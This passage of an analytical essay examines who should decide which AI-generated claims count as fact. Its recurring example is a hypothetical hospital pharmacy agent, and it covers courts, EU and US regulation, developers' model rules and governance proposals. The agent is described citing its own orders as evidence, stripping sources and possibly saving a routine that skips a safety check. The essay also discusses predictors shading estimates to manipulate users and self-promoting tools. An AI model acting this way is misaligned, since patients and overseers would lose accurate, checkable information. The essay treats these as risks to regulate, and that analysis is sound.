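The Justice Department, which has a seat on the committee, cast the only vote against publishing the first draft. It argues that existing rules already cover the relevant evidence, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The Washington Legal Foundation agrees with the aim but warns in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the text would encourage unreliable evidence. The revised draft partly addresses this concern by making expert testimony the normal route, so a party would gain little by leaving the expert out.

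The definition has caused more trouble. In its formal comment, the Washington Legal Foundation pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice worried about location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. The article also relays a complaint that poorer litigants couldn't afford the technical experts the rule would require. Changing "machine-generated" to "artificial intelligence" did not end the argument. At panels in October 2026, speakers still struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The pharmacy's record is hard to classify for the same reason. A language model wrote "A + B: safe together", but an ordinary database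 stores the line and returns it on request, so a lawyer could describe the printout either way.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, accepts that there is a gap but would fill it differently. He writes, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. He looks for a solution in hearsay law, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered as true. The committee had thought hearsay a poor fit because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But the lack of cross-examination could also be a reason to exclude the statement.

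The committee decided in May not to seek comments on the revised rule until it had heard from technical experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The latest account, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026), describes officials moving towards shelving the project in early November.

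#### What judges have done in the meantime

Existing rules have worked tolerably well for expert testimony. In August 2026, a federal court in Tacoma excluded an expert whose report cited academic articles that AI tools had invented. Without his testimony, the plaintiff had too little evidence, and the court dismissed her claims for good (NWSidebar, *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations*, 2026). The court didn't have to decide whether the expert's conclusions were true, so she may have lost even though they were.

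A New York judge took a milder view in April 2025 of an expert who had asked ChatGPT how best to fix a hammer head to its handle. The expert had decades of experience and used the answer only to confirm a report he had already written. *No Problem with Expert's Using ChatGPT to Confirm His Work* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) reports that the judge saw little risk that the software had impaired the expert's judgement. That seems right about the expert's own opinion, but ChatGPT's confirmation was worth little, since nobody had shown how often it would have agreed with a bad design.

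Cases without an expert are less predictable. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted. Defence experts said that somebody had probably used AI to create them, and that metadata showed several modifications to the evidence. The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without a better explanation of how they were made. Another court, however, admitted location data from an Apple AirTag through a witness who could not explain how the device works. Both cases appear in papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), whose reporter thought that the Gogic court may have stretched the rule on authenticity to address a concern about reliability. The Justice Department's argument therefore holds best for cases with an expert, which Rule 707 was not meant to cover.

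Some tribunals give AI opinions no weight. In a 2026 dispute over spiders in a block of flats in British Columbia, the residents submitted several AI-generated opinions blaming a neighbour's vegetable plants. The tribunal ignored them because expert evidence must come from a known individual with known qualifications, according to Mondaq's *Expert Reports Generated By Artificial Intelligence Are Prone To Being Ignored*. This rule is easy to apply and gives the other side a person to question, but it would exclude accurate AI systems as well as bad ones.

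Courts are also deciding how much the other side may see of how an AI-generated claim was produced. In September 2026 a Nevada judge ordered an expert to disclose the case summaries ChatGPT had made for him, but protected the questions he had typed, as National Law Review's *An Expert’s AI History Is Not an Open Book* explains. In Connecticut, a magistrate judge ordered one side to hand over the prompts its expert had used, but that order is on hold pending review, according to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026).

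The questions put to an AI system can matter a great deal. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports that an expert for the manufacturer 3M had asked ChatGPT to "Show how 3M is 0% at fault" for a factory explosion. 3M replied that he had reached his own conclusions before using AI to help with the report. Under the Nevada approach, the June patient's lawyers might see an agent's answer that no source warns against combining A and B, but not a prompt telling it to find evidence that the pair is safe. Ontario may go further, as Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that its rules committee has proposed making parties disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts.

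### How the EU AI Act treats a system that keeps learning

A lawsuit comes after someone has suffered harm. Regulators of medical products usually examine a system before hospitals may use it, and then must decide how much it can change before they examine it again.

Suppose the hospital is in the European Union and bought its agent from a software company. In a 2017 case brought by the French trade association Snitem, the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions. Such software generally needs an assessment by an outside body, which also makes it "high-risk" under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, delayed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on August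 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly, so the details could still change for hospitals.

Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and to take measures against any such feedback loops that remain. The pharmacy's agent created a loop of this kind when it drafted orders based on the safety claim and then cited those orders as evidence of standard practice. A developer could comply by preventing the agent from using its own orders to support a claim. But the Act sets no limit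 on how many errors may remain, and a developer might argue that the rule doesn't cover a claim about two drugs that is false but not "biased".

Article 43 of the Act requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the developer did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes do not count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

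The exception is sensible because an agent that updated its record every night would otherwise need a new assessment each time. But the developer writes the description and may write it too broadly. For example, "the agent adds drug-interaction entries from published sources" would cover both a true warning and a false reassurance. The outside body has to notice this and ask for limits. It might let the agent add warnings by itself but require a pharmacist to read the source before the agent adds a claim of safety.

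It is also unclear whether writing notes counts as learning under the Act, which describes adaptiveness as a self-learning ability that lets a system change while in use. The better reading is that it does, because a saved entry changes the system's behaviour, and the same request produces a different order afterwards. A developer could argue that the model learns nothing when it saves an entry, just as a word processor learns nothing from a new document. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, and examples about stored memory would be useful in them.

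The June patient would have little say in this. Anyone may complain to the national authority that supervises the market, but the Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision covers only the listed uses, not systems that are high-risk because they are medical devices.

### How the US FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve a plan for future changes together with the device itself. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the agency's guidance of December 2024 explains how to use it for AI. A *predetermined change control plan* has three parts:

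1. A description of the planned changes, which should be few, specific and possible to test.
2. A protocol for making them, covering the data, any retraining, the tests an update must pass, and how it reaches users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The company can release an update without asking again if it follows the plan and passes its tests, but should not release one that fails. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it gives the device a major new use. The plan may include updates the software makes automatically and updates that differ between hospitals.

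If a plan compares each version with the one before and tolerates a loss of half a percentage point, twenty updates could take an agent from 95% accuracy to 85% without failing a test. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally examined would limit the total loss to half a point.

Tests of overall accuracy are also poor at catching one bad entry. If the record covers 10,000 pairs of drugs and the company tests 300 at random after each update, there is only a 3% chance that the sample includes A and B. The update that added "A + B: safe together" would almost certainly pass. A plan could require the company to test every changed entry, which takes more work but checks the entries where new errors appear.

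The pharmacy's agent might avoid these rules. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations. Drug-interaction alerts often qualify. There would be a good argument for exempting an agent that linked each claim to its case report, but a bare "safe together" gives the pharmacist nothing to review. By removing the sources from its notes, the agent may have turned itself into a device that needs approval, without the hospital or the developer deciding to change its legal status.

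### Which changes to the pharmacy's memory would count

If both regimes applied to the agent, and the developer's documents described only adding interaction entries from published sources, the regimes would probably treat the agent's changes as follows.

| Change | EU AI Act | FDA change plan |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adds a correct warning about two drugs | No new assessment | No new application if the update passes its tests |
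| The agent adds "A + B: safe together" | No new assessment, though the duty to control feedback loops still applies | Same as for a correct warning, unless a test includes this pair |
| The agent saves a routine that skips the interaction check | New assessment, because nobody planned the change and it weakens a safeguard | New application, because it could significantly affect safety |
| The agent begins drafting doses for newborns | New assessment if the original purpose excluded them | New application if this is a major new use |
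| The agent copies an April order that left out heart monitoring | Would probably escape notice | Would probably escape notice |

The last change is the hardest to regulate because nobody edits a rule or adds a claim, so no event triggers a review. The experiments on agents that copy earlier work suggest that behaviour can shift in this way. Companies would have to catch such a shift while monitoring devices after release, which both regimes expect them to do. Monitoring that counts only crashes and complaints would miss an agent that had stopped asking for heart tracings.

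Both laws have a category for the routine that skips the check, but someone must first learn that the routine exists. A hospital could have the software block any change to a safety check until a person had compared the change with the approved description. The legal test would then apply before the next order instead of after an accident.

### Governments that set standards for truth

Medical regulators ask whether a product is safe and works. Some governments have also told companies how their models should handle truth in general.

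#### The US order on models the government buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, and sets two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may build in partisan or ideological judgements only if the user asks for them or can readily see them.

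In memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025, the White House's budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must put the principles into their contracts and collect at least a vendor's acceptable-use policy, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They can ask for more, such as evaluation results, but should avoid demanding model weights. Most of this evidence describes how a company built and tested its model, so an agency could read all of it without learning whether a specific claim the model makes, such as one about two drugs, is correct.

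The agency that buys the model judges whether the vendor has complied. If it ends a contract because the vendor broke the terms and failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time, it can charge the vendor the cost of removing the model. The vendor can dispute this before a contract appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims. Users can send feedback but cannot appeal this way.

Any buyer may set standards for what it buys. A rule that a model's answers must indicate uncertainty would help a nurse at a veterans' hospital. If she asked about A and B, a compliant model's answer would have to include the fact that the evidence came from one unmonitored patient. The duty to disclose built-in judgements also helps people with opposing politics, since each side can check for the other's bias.

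The objection concerns who decides what counts as dogma. The order uses diversity policy as its example, and the ideas it opposes include unconscious bias and systemic racism. Some of these ideas are partly empirical, and researchers dispute how large the effects are. An agency head who reports to the president is poorly placed to judge a model's answers about them impartially. The effect could also spread beyond government, because a company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everybody than to maintain two. The order's light documentation requirements reduce this risk but also make its promise of truth harder to enforce.

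#### China's rules on accuracy and permitted content

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services that the public can use. They require providers to take effective measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable, and to improve the truthfulness of their training data. The first draft required the content itself to be true and accurate, but the final version dropped this requirement because no provider could have guaranteed it.

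The same measures require content to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit material such as incitement to overthrow the state. When providers find illegal content, they must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

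A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, describes how providers test themselves. They need a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. They also need 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The refusal rate must be at least 95% for the first set and at most 5% for the second. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

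Inaccuracy is one of the 31 risks, and it applies chiefly to services such as medical information. The document describes it as content that seriously conflicts with scientific common sense or mainstream understanding. That definition would cover a model that recommended bleach for a fever. It works badly for A and B, because if most published sources wrongly called the pair safe, an early warning would look inaccurate.

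Supporters can fairly say that China gives providers specific duties and numerical tests, and that the 5% limit discourages models from refusing everything sensitive. Users can also complain to the provider or report it to the authorities. But the state decides both whether an answer is accurate and whether it is politically acceptable, and an accurate answer can still be unacceptable. A provider that fears a penalty has no reason to distinguish between inaccurate answers and politically unacceptable ones. It can seek review of an official decision through the ordinary administrative process, but it would be arguing with the authorities that license its service.

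The measures exclude organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public. They would therefore not cover a hospital's internal drug record, although staff would still have to follow China's medical laws.

### What developers tell their models to do

Most claims never reach a court or a regulator. When evidence conflicts, a model's answer depends first on its developer. Two large developers publish the rules they aim to train into their models.

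Under the December 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, models should not steer users towards an agenda and should take an objective point of view by default. Where people hold different views, a model should describe the significant ones fairly, without creating a false balance when the evidence clearly favours one side. It should mention uncertainty when that would, or should, change what the user does. It should not flatter users, including by agreeing with them when they are wrong. The first version, from May 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

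Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. It says Claude should hold beliefs with as much confidence as the evidence supports, even where this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. Claude should withhold its own opinions on questions such as abortion, where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, but state clear facts plainly even if some users dislike them. Anthropic also asks Claude to protect users' independent thinking by offering balanced views and encouraging them to reason for themselves. Anthropic accepts that people may rely on a source they can't check, as they do with a good doctor or encyclopedia, provided they would trust it less if it became unreliable.

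The two sets of rules agree on most questions about A and B. An agent built on either company's model should tell a nurse that the claim rests on one case report, if it knows. The bigger difference concerns official bodies. If a drug regulator's leaflet still calls the pair safe after several hospitals have published good evidence of harm, Anthropic's text explicitly allows Claude to side with the evidence. This could warn patients earlier, but only if the model weighs the studies better than the regulator does. When the model is wrong, it will contradict the regulator in thousands of conversations at once. A model can reduce that risk by reporting the official position alongside its own assessment.

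Neither text does much about memory. The Model Spec tells models to give no authority to instructions found in tool outputs or documents unless somebody with standing has delegated it, much as SAFE-Mem limits what a web page can establish. This would stop a planted line that reads "ignore the pharmacist". A stored line that reads "A + B: safe together" gives no instruction, so a model may simply believe it. If an earlier step removed the word "may", a model can follow its developer's rules on uncertainty perfectly and still sound too sure. (The rules are also aims of training, and models sometimes break them.)

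#### Who changes these rules, and who can object

The companies write the texts and decide when to change them. OpenAI publishes dated versions, so outsiders can compare them. In August 2025 it reported a survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries about how its models should behave, and it adopted some of the changes their answers suggested. Anthropic asks outside experts and its own Claude models for comments and expects to revise its constitution as it learns. The constitution doesn't cover some models that Anthropic trains for specialised purposes.

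In both cases, people can give their views but have no vote in the decision. A nurse who thinks a model has misjudged the evidence on A and B can rate the answer or report it. A researcher can publish a test showing that the model breaks its published rules. Neither text gives them a right to a reasoned decision or to appeal to a body outside the company. A consumer regulator might act if a company's description of its model were deceptive, but when a text mostly states aims, it is hard for the company's conduct to make it deceptive.

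If a developer keeps control, it can correct a harmful rule in days, while the US evidence committee has spent three years studying AI without adopting a rule. Unlike a court, the developer can also see data on millions of conversations. But it earns money from the model, and it may prefer an answer that avoids controversy to one that a small group of experts would defend.

A hospital has more leverage than a single user because it signs a contract. It can ask for notice before the developer changes the model or its rules, time to test the new version, and the right to keep using the old one during testing. It can also insist that its own pharmacists decide what enters the drug record. The developer would still control how the model reasons about the claims the pharmacists accept.

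## Proposals for dividing authority over AI claims

Even if a contract lets the hospital's pharmacists decide what enters the drug record, they still depend on the developer's model to find and summarise the evidence, and on other hospitals to report cases like the one in June. Several recent proposals divide this work between people and machines, but they disagree about how much of the judging an AI system should do.

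### Testing the agent or restricting its job

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, expect AI systems to do a growing share of it. They define an epistemic AI agent as an entity that can pursue goals such as gaining knowledge and avoiding error without sustained human input, and that actively shapes the information around it. The pharmacy's agent fits this definition because it searches for interactions by itself and its entries change what ward staff read.

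One proposal is that people should trust an AI agent that keeps and acts on what it learns only if it meets three conditions. The first is competence. Experts would test this in each domain against agreed thresholds before wide deployment, and would have to keep testing as the agent learns. The tests would cover whether the agent updates related claims. For example, an agent that reads a warning about A and B should also revise its claim about heart monitoring. The agent should also be able to tell an established fact from an inference, an opinion and a guess.

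The next condition, falsifiability, requires the agent to state its claims so that others can show them to be wrong. On request, it should set out its evidence, how it weighed conflicting sources, and what would disprove its conclusion. For example, "One patient tolerated A with B; withdraw this if a monitored patient develops a dangerous rhythm" is much better than "A + B: safe together", which includes none of this information. Finally, the agent should show epistemic virtue, which means avoiding false statements, admitting the limits of its knowledge and revising its claims when the evidence changes. Testers would judge this from its behaviour.

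The conditions catch different failures, because a very accurate agent may still leave nobody able to spot its rare mistakes, and a perfectly open one may be incompetent. But explanations are easier to produce than to verify. Marchal and colleagues concede that a model may make up its printed reasoning afterwards, and that people sometimes trust a system more simply because it explains itself. An agent could therefore pass a test of falsifiability with well-written reasons that had nothing to do with its answer. A stated condition for withdrawal is less vulnerable, since staff can check whether it has been met regardless of how the agent arrived at it.

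Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that language models are epistemic agents. They describe text generation as a walk through a network of words, in which the model repeatedly assigns probabilities to the next word and picks one. On their account, this process distinguishes continuations only by how likely they are, not by whether they are true. They coin the word "Epistemia" for the substitution of plausible wording for evaluation. They think the harm persists even when the answers are accurate, because readers receive a conclusion without judging any evidence.

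They therefore want regulators to look beyond the content of a model's text and consider where the text may replace somebody's judgement. The pharmacy's agent could find and summarise papers on A and B, but a named pharmacist would decide whether the pair is safe and answer for that decision. They also want disclosures to list the checks a system did not make. For A and B, a label might read "no patient records searched; no check for copied sources", which would help a pharmacist far more than a label stating that AI wrote the entry.

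Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further than the evidence when they write that a language model cannot withhold judgement because it must always produce an output. That output can be "unknown", as it was in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark whenever the shared memory was empty. The model was following instructions, so this doesn't show that models can detect their own uncertainty. The proposed rules also have practical problems. For any claim, countless possible checks are left undone, so a hospital would have to specify which ones matter for each kind of claim. A pharmacist who has approved 200 drafts in a row without changing one may be formally accountable while the agent makes the decisions.

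A hospital could adopt most of both proposals without settling the philosophical dispute, but the choice becomes harder if an agent passes every test. Marchal and colleagues would let an agent act autonomously in fields such as medicine once it met public thresholds for error, set with the help of experts, educators and community representatives. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would not consider a high score enough, because somebody still has to bear responsibility for the judgement and they don't think a language model can.

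### Keeping track of who said what

If several agents contribute to a claim, people also need to know which agent did what. Marchal and colleagues propose tamper-proof credentials that name an agent's owner, its model version and the main data behind it. When one agent asks another a question, both would log the exchange in a standard format, and nobody could alter the logs later. If two hospitals' agents disagreed about A and B, a third "verifier" agent could compare their logs and rule on the dispute, and it would log its own reasoning.

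Such logs could show that the second hospital's entry came from the first hospital's website, if the blog in between also kept them. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme would have gaps if large developers opted out, and that people might then use a missing label to cast doubt on genuine material. Identity records could also help governments or companies track who wrote what. Even a complete log shows only where a claim came from, so a verifier built on the same model as the two agents may trace their reasoning correctly and still repeat their mistake.

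Yoshua Bengio proposes building the distinction between a claim and its source into a model's training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a "Scientist AI" whose core only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Before training, software would rewrite the data so that direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations appear as facts, and nearly everything else appears as "source S asserted X", with details such as the date. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio puts even the claims in scientific papers in the "source S asserted X" form. *AI Safety*, another 2026 paper, gives the example of a company that declares its product safe, and treats this as evidence that the company made the declaration, not as proof that the product is safe.

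Typed provenance makes a similar distinction between reports and observations, but Bengio's system would also have to estimate whether the claim behind each report is true. In the pharmacy, "a 2019 report states that one patient appeared to tolerate A with B" would be certain. "A and B are safe together" would be a hypothesis with a probability. Suppose that probability starts at 50%, and that the pair, if unsafe, harms one patient in 5,000. A single unharmed patient is then certain if the pair is safe and 99.98% likely if it isn't. Taken at face value, the report raises the probability of safety to

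1 / (1 + 0.9998) ≈ 50.005%

Even 300 unharmed patients would raise it only to about 51.5%. A system that calculated this correctly would have no grounds for writing "safe together", even if the ward display had little room for text.

A predictor could still be dangerous if it learned to shade its estimates to get people to do what it wanted. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by never rewarding the system for what happens after people act on its predictions. They also derive a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

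chance ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training data, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. C is the most that training can multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers and nothing in the training favours them, but they have not measured either number in a working system.

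The sorting step is the weakest part of the plan so far. The paper sets out requirements for a sorting algorithm but not a finished one, and whoever writes the sorting rules will have a good deal of authority over what the system believes. For instance, the system might accept a reading from a faulty heart monitor as fact. Little text outside mathematics and science would qualify as factual, so the system also might not learn what "X is true" means in history or politics. Bengio and colleagues reply that every report also trains the system to estimate the hidden claim behind it, but they treat this as a premise that experiments still need to confirm.

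LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, states that the safety argument doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor. Those are the pharmacy's main problems. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, but an agent could ask it about A and B, receive "50.005%", and save "probably safe" in its own notes.

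### A shared trunk with local branches

One difficulty is finding a record that agents can safely treat as settled. Marchal and colleagues suggest "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have vetted. Libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain them. The proposal leaves open how to correct entries that turn out to be wrong.

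*How should AI knowledge be governed?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Open Cognitive Graph for schools, which maps concepts, common misconceptions and what a pupil has to understand before moving on. The teaching system's language model would have to follow the graph when it explains something. The graph has a trunk of widely agreed material and branches where communities adapt it to their own needs.

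In the proposal's hypothetical example, pupils struggle to move from energy as a property of objects to the conservation of energy. Science teachers propose adding two steps in between, "energy transfer" and "system boundaries". Software checks that the change creates no circular requirements, researchers compare it with studies of how children learn, and a few schools try it. The teachers then adopt it in their own branch. Later, an academic committee accepts it into the trunk, and it spreads to every other branch. A public log records who proposed the change and what evidence supported it. In an emergency, the committee can return the trunk to an earlier version.

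This structure lets the people who notice a problem fix it locally without waiting for a national decision. A hospital could use it with a national list of drug interactions as the trunk and its own additions as a branch. After the June case, the hospital could suspend the claim about A and B in its branch the same day and send the evidence to the national committee.

Li and colleagues accept that committees are slower than companies, and that political pressure can distort their judgement. They also want urgent safety corrections in the trunk to override local changes, so if the national committee issued a correction that wrongly listed drugs A and B as safe to combine, every hospital would receive the error at once. A sensible fix would be to let branches be stricter than the trunk but never laxer. This works for drugs, because withholding a combination is usually the cautious choice, but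 it doesn't work for rival accounts in a history lesson, because neither account is more cautious than the other.

Li and colleagues would keep each view in disputes of that kind in a separate branch and not rule on which is true. This avoids forcing a false consensus, but people would then argue over which claims are settled enough for the trunk, and some would demand a branch for a view that the evidence has already ruled out. No school has tested the arrangement, so nobody knows how often these arguments would halt it.

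### Early trust that is hard to withdraw

A trunk is useful only if people trust it, but they may keep trusting it after something better appears. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from the research group Forethought, calls this "trust lock-in". People adopt tools they trust, and wide adoption makes a tool more trusted, so an early, mediocre tool could stay dominant for years, especially if it recommends itself and criticizes its rivals. Forethought worries most about tools that judge misinformation, since a widely trusted one would influence what people believe about nearly everything else.

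The effect can be strong even if most users are open to changing. Suppose a better tool exists and 10% of users reconsider their choice each year. Four in five of them ask the tool they already use, which recommends itself, and the rest consult an independent test and switch. Only 2% of the remaining users then leave each year, so it takes about 34 years for half of the original users to leave. If half of those who reconsidered saw the independent test, it would take about 14 years.

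Forethought wants tools that outsiders can inspect, with a trail of evidence for settling disputes about which tools deserve trust. Organisations too small to build a leading tool could still publish evaluations of other organisations' tools. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* adds that as many people as possible should have a technically capable institution they trust to check the tools. Groups that distrust each other could then use different auditors and still compare results.

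Audits work best on questions whose answers someone can verify. For other questions, Forethought warns of "epistemic misalignment", in which a powerful tool steers people away from the truth without anyone noticing. If developers train a tool on what users find illuminating, it may become better at satisfying them than at being right, and auditors who also find its answers satisfying would miss the problem.

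One response to lock-in is to delay such tools until they are good enough. Forethought points out that some tool will come first anyway, and if careful developers wait, it may come from less careful ones. That is a good reason to build early versions, but nobody has to commit to them permanently. A hospital could adopt an agent now and insist on being able to move its drug record, with all the links to sources, to another company's software.

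### One decider or several

A single national body that ruled on A and B would give every hospital the same answer, so a patient's treatment would not change halfway through if she moved between hospitals. She would also know whom to hold responsible for a careless ruling, whereas if an agent, a pharmacist, a committee and a developer each made part of the decision, each could blame the others.

Several bodies deciding together can make fewer mistakes than one, but only if they don't all make the same ones. Suppose one body is right 95% of the time. Three weaker bodies, each right 90% of the time, would reach the right answer by majority vote about 97% of the time if their errors were independent. Now suppose half of each body's errors come from a reference book that all three use, so they are all wrong together in 5% of cases, while their other errors remain independent. The majority is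 then right only about 94% of the time, slightly less often than the single body. Marchal and colleagues fear a similar problem if most people rely on agents trained on overlapping data for similar goals.

The number of deciders also affects how easily an outsider can control the result. If a drug company has an independent 10% chance of winning over each body, it has a 10% chance of controlling a single decider but only a 2.8% chance of controlling a majority of three. If each of the three has a veto, however, the company has a 27% chance of being able to block a decision, because it needs to win over only one of them.

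How much harm a veto can do depends on the claim. Suppose three pharmacists decide which of an AI system's claims enter a hospital's record. If any one of them could block the claim that drugs A and B are safe together, the worst likely result would be that some patients missed a useful combination, but if any one could block a warning, patients might die. The hospital should therefore require broad agreement to admit a claim of safety, but let one pharmacist suspend such a claim or post a warning. Removing a warning should take several people. These rules will produce some needless warnings, and staff ignore warnings when there are too many, so the hospital would have to review them regularly.

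### Leaving the decision to users

Some people would prefer that nobody officially decide which claims count as fact. Adults already choose their newspapers and doctors, and a government or company with that authority can abuse it. Marchal and colleagues consider a "marketplace of epistemic models", where users pick a system whose approach to evidence they like, such as one that challenges them or one that gives quick answers. They add that this would need clear labels, auditable standards and independent tests of each system's competence.

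Even with those safeguards, people may choose whichever system agrees with them. Gooen's *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (2025), which he labels speculative fiction, imagines that AI could help people preserve false beliefs indefinitely by always supplying another defence. The story is not evidence, but the persuasion experiments make it hard to dismiss. Mistakes can also harm people who did not choose the system. If a nurse picks an agent that tells her A and B are safe, the patient bears the risk of an error.

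Marchal and colleagues suggest a compromise in which every agent would refuse to do a few things, such as incite violence or create an immediate danger to public health, but would otherwise add context and leave the user in control. Someone curious about the flat-Earth theory could read its arguments in full, along with the reasons scientists reject it. That seems right when the user is the main person affected, but the ward's drug record affects too many other people for this approach.

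### Keeping every claim open to challenge

A final decider may also be unnecessary if any question can always be reopened. Marchal and colleagues hope that people who disagree about facts could still agree on a procedure that is transparent, accountable, decentralised and always open to revision. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) includes "community notes for everything", which would attach context to misleading material anywhere on the internet if a large share of readers found the context helpful. Science already works roughly this way, since no body can declare a theory true forever and researchers can reopen any result if they find new evidence.

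A nurse who must decide tonight whether to give a patient both A and B or withhold one can't wait for such a process to finish. Until someone challenges a claim, people act on whatever the record contains, so whoever wrote the entry has in effect decided whether it counts as fact. People may never challenge some false claims, such as one that overlooks a very rare danger.

Still, the hospital can decide what staff should do for now without claiming to know whether drugs A and B are safe. It could require heart monitoring for 30 days, after which the order lapses unless a pharmacist reviews the evidence and renews it. Someone would still have to make that temporary decision, and the hospital would also need to pay someone to look for problems in entries that nobody has questioned.

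### Four claims and who could decide them

How much of this is needed depends on whether people discover the fact or create it by declaration, and on what could go wrong in the meantime. The table applies the proposals to four claims. In the permission example, a patient allows the hospital's agent to send her list of medicines to her daughter. The historical dispute is over who fired first at Lexington, Massachusetts, in April 1775, at the start of the American Revolutionary War.

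| | A theorem with a machine-checked proof | "A + B: safe together" | A patient's permission | Who fired first at Lexington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits it | A proof checker, with mathematicians who have vetted the statement | Two pharmacists who have read the sources | The software, acting on the patient's own message | Editors admit the surviving accounts, but no final answer |
| On what evidence | A valid proof of the intended statement | Large, independent sets of patient records or trials | A verified message showing what she allowed, for whom and until when | Dated testimony and letters, each with its author |
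| Who may contest it | Anyone who can read the statement or run the checker | Any patient or member of staff; an agent may flag new evidence | The patient, or anyone who doubts that she sent the message | Anyone with a new source or a better reading of an old one |
| Who can reverse it | The people who maintain the library of proofs | Any pharmacist can suspend it; the drugs committee can restore it | The patient, or someone with legal power to act for her | Editors can revise the account, but nobody can close the question |
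| What may be done meanwhile | Mathematicians can prove results that begin "if this theorem holds" | Doctors use another drug, or staff monitor the patient's heart | The agent sends nothing | Writers can report both versions |

A formally proved theorem needs the least supervision after it is accepted. Independent programs can recheck the proof at any time, so most later disputes will be about whether the formal statement means what people think it means. If the theorem fails, a mathematician who made a result conditional on it loses little, because "if this theorem holds, so does mine" remains true.

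The pharmacy may never collect enough evidence to admit the claim "safe together". It could admit a narrower one, such as "no dangerous rhythm in 4,000 monitored patients". If those patients are typical of the ones on its wards, it can be 95% confident that the risk is below about one in 1,300. The risk could still be one in 5,000, and a doctor who knows the upper limit can decide whether the combination is worth it for a particular patient. The agent could help by gathering the records.

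The patient has the final say on whether she has given permission. The agent may still have to check whether she sent the message and whether it covers a new prescription. If she withdraws permission on Friday, the agent must stop that day, even though she cannot take back a list that her daughter received on Thursday.

At Lexington, the militia's captain swore that the British troops had fired without provocation, while British officers reported that the colonists had fired first. Bengio's scheme would record both statements in the data as things people said, and the system would estimate the probability of each version. The trunk-and-branch scheme would put the date and the documents in the trunk and give each rival interpretation its own branch. A museum could describe the disagreement on a label without harming anyone.

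Some historical disputes affect living people, such as when survivors of a massacre ask a government for compensation. A court may have to decide who gets paid while historians are still arguing. The court could order the government to pay without requiring an encyclopedia or an AI system to treat the court's version of events as beyond dispute.
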